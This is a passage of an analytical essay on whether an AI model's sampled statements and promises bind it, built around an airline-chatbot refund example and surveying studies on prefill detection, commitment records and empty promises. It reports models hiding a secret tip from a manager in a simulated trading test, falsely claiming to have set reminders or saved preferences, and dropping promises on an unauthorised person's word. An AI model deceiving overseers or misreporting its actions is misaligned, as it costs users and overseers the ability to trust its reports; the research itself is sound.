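H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all tokens, and natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. If the model gives one token all the probability, the entropy is zero. The airline's split of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 nats.

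They report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model continues its own text than when it continues other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies, which is what two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003 would give. On ordinary web pages, the median was 1.74 nats.

The comparison between models gives better evidence, because web pages and chat replies differ in more than who wrote them. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for the largest models, which had around 70 billion parameters, and practically zero for those with about 2 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before its instruction training.

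This recognition doesn't require memory of writing the text. The gap also appeared when the researchers placed a model's answers in the user's turn or removed the chat format. A model can respond to its own style, or to the fact that it would have given each word a high probability, when it first processes the text in a new context. G. and Lindsey leave open how much each contributes.

In the airline example, low entropy means that once the assistant itself has written "refundable", the rest of its reply, about how to cancel and when the money will arrive, may vary less between samples than that word did. The customer can't infer from the fluency of these sentences that "refundable" was equally certain.

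### Comparing a reply with a stored plan

When G. and Lindsey asked a model directly whether somebody had prefilled its answer, it used different information. For each token, the model computes vectors that it can use when processing later tokens, and the program saves them in the key-value cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that this cache makes its earlier internal states available to later computation.

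The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B answer a request and then report whether the beginning of its answer was prefilled. In one version, the user asked it to think of a food, and the answer began with a prefilled phrase about haggis. The model correctly reported a prefill. The researchers then replaced the cached vectors for the user's words with those from a request to describe haggis. The text in the model's turn stayed the same, but the model no longer reported a prefill.

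They repeated this for five kinds of topic. Before the replacement, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. When the model had freely chosen a food, the researchers could also make it report a prefill that had never happened by swapping in the vectors for the haggis request. This reverse swap worked for all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for it varied.

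The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict. So the model doesn't seem to label its words as its own while it writes them. It compares the answer with the plan stored at the user's words when a question requires it.

A prefill that departs from the plan also raises entropy. G. and Lindsey tested whether the model bases its verdict on the same surprise signal that influences entropy by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. The automatic reaction to self-written text and the explicit report about it evidently depend on different mechanisms. A model could therefore react strongly to an edited transcript and still fail to report the edit, or report it without any sign in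 its entropy.

### Recognising an answer without knowing its reason

A model therefore has some privileged access to its past. Within a single context, it can access states that came before an answer, which a customer reading the transcript cannot do. It has no such advantage over the developer, who could recompute those states from the model's weights and the exact text.

This access helps the assistant little with "refundable", however. The stored plan comes from the text before the draw, which was the same for the forty customers who read "refundable" and the sixty who read "not refundable". By comparing an answer with the plan, the model can judge roughly whether it is the kind of thing it would say. At probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, either answer would probably pass that check. The assistant could correctly recognise "refundable" as its own and still have nothing to explain why it said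 that instead of the opposite.

The same limit applies to tests in which the prefilled text sounds natural. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts a complete answer that argues for a position in a conversational tone, and later asks the model whether all the earlier text was its own. The model may reply only "me" or "not me". A model that always answered correctly would know which words it had produced. That might give it a thin form of the ownership Keshet demands, but it would not show why the model had produced those words.

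Models usually give reasons when asked for them. Shkolnikov found that after the program drew an option and put it in the conversation, the model's explanations supported that option, although only the draw had selected it. When he supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason. A listener couldn't have distinguished these faithful explanations from the ones the model invented when the text contained no reason.

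*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) takes a similar view of the explanations models give after a mistake. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to identify which text a teenager had written. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked each model to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. Yet the study describes the pattern as confession without correction, and concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of what produced the judgement.

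*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Binder and co-authors trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information that observers of its behaviour lacked. But Song and co-authors found that models' judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt always listed the correct answer first. The models then tended to choose the first answer but gave other reasons for their choices.

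The overview also cites a study by Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that had demonstrably not caused them. People who do this are still answerable for what they say, as is the clerk who tossed a coin and so had no reason for his answer. A model's ignorance of its own reasons therefore can't by itself show that its statements carry no commitment.

When the customer asks, "Why did you say my ticket was refundable?", she may be asking for support for the claim, which Brandom requires of anyone who makes an assertion. The assistant can respond by looking up the fare conditions, even if they played no part in its original answer. Or she may be asking what caused the assistant to say it. Shkolnikov refers here to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who distinguished a reason that merely makes sense of an action from the reason for which someone acted.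 If the assistant answers that it had mistaken her fare for a flexible one, she may think this is why it made the statement, when the explanation only makes sense of it. A more honest reply would be, "I can't tell what led to that answer. I have now checked your fare conditions, and they exclude refunds."

An auditor can get better evidence of what caused a statement by changing the input than by asking the model. Shkolnikov did this with a simulated trader that had acted on a secret tip and was then questioned about it by its manager, varying whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, so the manager's knowledge influenced the answer. The effects also depended heavily on wording, and with negatively phrased questions they shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point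 for Qwen.

The airline could do the same by removing a line about flexible fares from the assistant's instructions and measuring whether the probability of "refundable" drops from 0.4. A drop would show that the line helped raise the probability, but it wouldn't explain why the random draw produced "refundable" rather than another word.

### When the context is gone

Everything the model can consult about its earlier state depends on the text that produced that state. If the airline's software sends the complete conversation to the same model the next morning, the model recomputes the same vectors and can compare its answer with its plan as well as it could the day before.

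It does matter if the software has dropped the assistant's reasoning. Suppose that yesterday's reasoning raised the probability of "refundable" to 0.99, and that the model would give the word only 0.01 without it. When the model rereads the conversation, it compares its answer with a state it was not in when it wrote the answer. It might well conclude that somebody had inserted the word, although it had produced the word itself after working through the fare table. The experiments did not test this case, but G. and Lindsey's swaps suggest that the model's verdict would depend on its current state. A different model that took over the conversation would likewise compare the answer with its own predictions, not those of the model that wrote it.

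A summary gives the assistant even less information. If it contains only "The assistant told the customer that her ticket is refundable", the assistant has no earlier turn whose plan it could consult. Shkolnikov's models easily recovered any choice in their context, but here that ability becomes a weakness. If the software that wrote the summary added "because she has a flexible fare", the assistant would probably report this as its reason, whether or not it had influenced the statement.

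In a new chat, the customer may have to tell the assistant what it said, because the model's fixed parameters don't record her conversation. The assistant could at most estimate how likely it would be to give such an answer. An estimate of 0.4 would make her account believable but wouldn't confirm it, so she would need her screenshot.

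## Commitments kept in an explicit record

An airline could keep a record of what its assistant tells a customer, just as the customer can by taking a screenshot. A commitment record is a store outside the model that lists what the assistant has asserted or promised, to whom, and whether it still stands. Under this proposal, a sampled output binds the assistant later only if a person or program has deliberately entered it in the record.

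An explicit record implements Hamblin's commitment store, a device for analysing arguments, as software. It also allows commitments to last without requiring the model's beliefs to last. An entry stays in the record even if the airline replaces the model or shortens the conversation.

### A memory that corrects its own entries

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early record of this kind for claims. It stored each of a model's answers as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. The researchers also supplied weighted rules, such as that every dog has a tail. A solver then searched for the set of labels that minimized the total weight of overturned answers and broken rules.

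Suppose the airline's record contains "the ticket is refundable" with a weight of 0.4 and "the fare is Basic" with a weight of 0.9, and a rule with a weight of 1 excludes refunds on Basic fares. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for overturning the fare class and 0.4 for overturning "refundable", so the solver overturns "refundable". But if faulty reasoning had first raised the probability of "refundable", and therefore its weight, to 0.99, the solver would have overturned the correct fare class instead.

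A second mechanism, feedback, added stored beliefs to the model's prompt. Before each new question, the program selected the three that would clash most with a possible answer. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt included the statement that a swallow is not a fish.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy by F1, a score that falls when the system accepts false statements or misses true ones. They measured consistency by the share of applicable rules that the stored answers satisfied.

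| System | Accuracy (F1, %) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The model's errors were unusually easy to catch this way. It recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules against putting something in two incompatible categories remove many such errors. They would help less with a model that made plausible mistakes about fare conditions.

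The solver also introduced errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and many weak rules together outweighed a strong one. Feedback could spread an early mistake. After receiving its own false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

### Newer records for claims

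Recent systems apply the same idea to more capable models. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) gives models a set of premises and several related questions to answer with "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". A program translates each answer into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether all the formulas and premises can be true together. An answer of "unknown" adds no commitment. If the answers conflict with each other or with the premises, the solver identifies which ones cause the conflict, and the model revises one or more of them.

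With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. Consistency is much easier to enforce than truth, since a set of answers can be consistent and still wrong. The translation into logic also introduces errors. In a manual check, it got about 7% of the commitments wrong. Salla and colleagues report that these errors led the program to return "unknown", so it answered fewer questions but gave no additional false answers.

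Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, added the source of each claim and a log of every revision, both of which matter for a customer. The source can be the model's parameters, a retrieved document, an inference or something a user said. When a user corrects a stored claim, the program accepts the correction if its confidence in the claim is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the correction. Otherwise, it keeps the claim and logs the refusal. This rule addresses the excessive deference to objections that Kumaran and colleagues measured.

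On questions about 60 countries, the program accepted 12 of 27 true corrections to stored claims and 19 of 131 false ones. Most of that difference comes from the design, because the documents were far more likely to support a true correction. When the store had no entry on a point, the program accepted every correction, true or false.

Cochinescu also compared two ways of estimating confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens and the agreement among eight freshly sampled answers. The program worded its claims more firmly when the estimate was higher. With token probabilities, a correct claim had firmer wording than an incorrect one in 41% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With agreement, the figure was 66%. The test used only 60 facts, so neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance, and the model had only half a billion parameters. Several of the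 checks Cochinescu had specified in advance also failed, including the one for reducing contradictions, partly because the model rarely contradicted itself at a temperature of zero anyway.

Other designs rely less on the model. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a solver that checks an agent's stated beliefs and sends the agent an explanation of any inconsistency. In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026), a separate program stores the authoritative beliefs and calculates every update, while the agents contribute only hypotheses, arguments and evidence. That design doesn't assume that a model has stable beliefs of its own.

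### When earlier entries always win

All these systems need a rule for resolving clashes, and the choice of rule can determine what the customer is told. A problem about courts shows why. Suppose a conclusion holds only if two premises, P and Q, both hold, and three judges vote on them. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives this example:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
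|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". List and Pettit show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure can solve all such problems. A systematic procedure is, roughly, one that settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

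An airline's assistant can run into the dilemma if it samples several answers to each question and takes the majority, though this works well enough for a single question. Suppose a customer can have a refund only if her fare class allows refunds and the deadline has not passed. If three samples answer as the three judges did, the assistant will tell her that she meets both conditions and that she can't have a refund. In Salla and colleagues' tests, taking the majority of 20 samples per question raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent question sets only from 0.56 to 0.63.

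The assistant can prevent the contradiction by always giving priority to earlier entries. Under this rule, which List calls the priority-to-the-past rule, the assistant follows the majority on each new question unless its earlier answers already imply an answer. The result then depends on the order of the customer's questions.

| Order of questions | Recorded answers |
|---|---|
| P, then Q, then "P and Q" | Yes, yes, yes: she gets a refund |
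| "P and Q", then P, then Q | No, yes, no: she has missed the deadline |
| "P and Q", then Q, then P | No, yes, no: her fare class excludes refunds |

The samples are the same in every row. A customer who knew this could get the answer she wanted by asking about the fare class and the deadline first. List proves that when a single agent has inconsistent dispositions, its answers can depend on the order of the questions in this way. For a group, no procedure can rule this out, even if every member is consistent, if it must handle any combination of consistent views, count all members equally and settle every proposition.

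If a solver weighs all entries together, the order in which they arrived doesn't matter, because the same answers, weights and rules define the same problem. The dilemma remains, though, because if each majority has a weight of 2/3, overturning any one of them incurs the same penalty, and the solver has to break the tie arbitrarily. Feedback can also make the order matter again, since the stored answers that the model reads influence its next answer.

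Storing probabilities avoids the contradiction. If the three judges represent three equally likely possibilities, then P has a probability of 2/3, Q has 2/3, and "P and Q" has 1/3, which is coherent. The contradiction arises when a program rounds each probability to yes or no.

Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes another option, which is to vote only on the premises and let them determine the conclusion. This suits an airline well, because software can look up the fare class and the deadline and work out from them whether a refund is due.

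Salla and colleagues' repair method is close to the priority-to-the-past rule, since it favors the revision that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. Letting the model withdraw earlier answers, instead of changing only the latest one, raised average consistency from 0.89 to 0.91. Even though this gain is small, favoring earlier answers can still be harmful for claims, because if the assistant's first answer was a bad draw, the method tends to make later, better answers conform to it.

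The case for the rule is stronger for promises. List thinks it is most plausible where reversing a decision would be costly or damage the agent's credibility. An airline that has given the customer seat 14C shouldn't give it to the next passenger just because reweighing everyone's preferences would favour that passenger.

### Promises the assistant cannot keep

A record of promises is useful only if the system can act on them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises of later action that nothing in an assistant's tools or running environment can carry out. An assistant that runs only when a customer writes can't check her refund tomorrow morning. It can't email her a confirmation without an email tool, and its promise that a colleague will call her is empty if it can't contact one.

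Whether a promise is empty depends only on the system's configuration when the promise is made, so a program can detect an empty promise without waiting to see what happens. Tang and colleagues also counted it as a failure when an assistant claims to have done something it hasn't, such as setting a reminder, or promises something feasible but doesn't make the tool call needed to do it.

Five models received 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed in any of these ways, and how often models with a scheduling tool refused a request they could have fulfilled.

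| Model | Failed, no tools | Failed, no tools but limits stated | Failed, with a scheduler | Wrongly refused, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When the four smaller models had no tools and no information about their limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. With a memory tool, 28.8% still failed, and in about one reply in ten the model claimed to have saved a preference that it hadn't. Because a model's claim to have made an entry is unreliable, the entry has to come from the tool call.

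Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Stating the system's limits in the prompt lowered the smaller models' failure rate by 20.9 percentage points when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructions to call the right tool or decline lowered it by 40.6 points without tools and 4.4 with a scheduler, but raised wrong refusals by 8.8 points in the scheduler setup. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones lowered the failure rate by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and raised wrong refusals by only 0.8 points in the scheduler setup. Rewriting a reply removes the promise but doesn't schedule anything.

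The absolute rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and the checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators accepted. After correcting for those false alarms, the rate is still at least 31.5% for the smaller models without tools. About half of the requests came from templates, which produced more failures than real voice commands did.

### Who may cancel a promise

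Suppose the customer's sister writes to the airline that 14C is no longer needed. Under Singh's rule on release, her message has no effect unless the customer or the airline's policy has authorized her to cancel. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule in a workplace chat.

In each episode, a colleague, such as Alice, asks an assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. The researchers prefilled that agreement, so it was the same in every run. Later somebody cancels the request: Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The assistant then receives a message that the agenda is final, and the researchers observe whether it books the room. The assistant can go wrong by acting on a promise that Alice has released it from, or by dropping a promise because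 someone without the authority to cancel the request did so.

Without a written policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but when an unauthorised colleague cancelled, it dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83%. When the manager cancelled, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs, respectively. Some of this is forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

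When Alice cancelled and another colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8% of runs.

A record can make matters worse if it doesn't show that a promise has been cancelled. The researchers gave Gemma 4 12B a note that correctly stated what it had promised and to whom, but still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. The model acted on cancelled promises in 74% of runs with this note, compared with 53% without it. Adding the cancellation to the note lowered the rate to 32%.

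Wei and colleagues then let five models keep their own ledger of promises and changes. The table compares the models' results with and without the ledger, in per cent. The figures for wrongly dropped promises subtract the share that each model dropped when nobody had cancelled, so one is negative. A run counts as correct only if the assistant also informed the person concerned when it should have.

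| Model | Acted on a released promise: without / with ledger | Wrongly dropped a promise: without / with ledger | Correct with a policy: without / with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 6 | 9 / 67 | 44 / 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 0 | 33 / 48 | 63 / 73 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 / 4 | 11 / 55 | 59 / 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 24 | −3 / 16 | 35 / 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 / 0 | 22 / 31 | 49 / 83 |

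The ledger nearly eliminated one error in most models and increased the other in all five. In 42% to 85% of runs, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no power to cancel, and then acted on those records. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel corrected much of this. With the policy, adding the ledger raised the share of correct runs for every model, although only GPT-6 Luna's gain was clearly larger than chance could explain. The conversations were scripted and in English, so these rates may not carry over to an airline.

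### Two entries for the airline

The studies suggest what an entry should contain. The table sketches one for the refund answer and one for the seat.

| Field | Refund answer | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The ticket is refundable | The customer has seat 14C |
| Kind | Claim | Promise by the airline |
| To whom | The customer | The customer |
| Grounds | None: the assistant had not opened the fare conditions | The seat map showed 14C and 15C free |
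| Probability when stated | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The fare conditions exclude refunds | The customer, or someone she has named, gives up the seat, or the airline can no longer provide it |
| Who depends on it | The customer, who turned down a flexible ticket | The sister, who booked the next seat |
| Status | Said but not endorsed; withdrawn ten minutes later | Open |

The record needs a "said but not endorsed" label because the customer read "refundable" whether or not anyone meant to enter it in the record. If the record contained only deliberate entries, the assistant would have nothing to withdraw, and the airline would have no list of the customers it had misinformed. The label means the assistant should not defend the answer, but it doesn't settle what the airline owes. The tribunal in Moffatt's case looked at what the chatbot had told him, so an empty record would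 have done little to help Air Canada.

The entry should also preserve the words the customer saw. Cochinescu's program produced 31 admissions of the form "I was wrong, I said this", but in ten of them it had stored the old value without stating it earlier in the conversation.

The probability means something different in the two columns. For the refund, 0.4 is a reason to check before saying anything more. For the seat, 0.5 only shows that the assistant picked between equal options, which is no reason to reopen the choice.

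When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the entry should give the share of freshly sampled replies that reach the same answer, because the probability of the final word doesn't account for the chance that the model could have sampled different reasoning.

### Objections and replies

Binding can amplify a bad sample within one conversation, and a record can preserve that sample and spread it to other customers. Suppose the software recorded the assistant's first answer about a fare and reused it for the next hundred customers with that fare. On average, forty would be misinformed, as before. But either all hundred would read "refundable" or none would, so the standard deviation would rise from 4.9 customers to 49.

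The remedy is to require grounds for each entry. A claim about a fare should enter a shared record only if it comes from the fare database, and a promise to one customer should stay in her own record. A high probability doesn't count as grounds, because models also assign high probabilities to some false claims. Cochinescu's model, for example, gave an outdated capital city with an average token probability of 0.94.

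Somebody also has to decide what enters the record. If the model decides, the entry is another sampled output, and the same question arises about whether it counts as a commitment. This problem can be serious, as in Wei and colleagues' ledgers, which were full of cancellations that had no force. The airline can reduce the model's discretion if its software creates an entry only after a verifiable event, such as a successful call to the seat-booking tool. Chance may still influence whether the model makes the call, but a fixed rule can check the call before it takes effect, whereas it is too late to do this for a sentence the customer has already read.

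Finally, the model has to read the record and follow it. Llama 3.1 8B recorded 97% of valid releases in its ledger but still carried out the released promise in 24% of runs. The airline doesn't have to rely on the model for actions, because its booking system can block any attempt to move the customer out of 14C while the entry is open. Replies are harder to control, because although the airline can check each one against the record before the customer sees it, the check can be wrong. When Tang and colleagues compared their checker with human judgements, it was wrong about three in ten of the replies it flagged.
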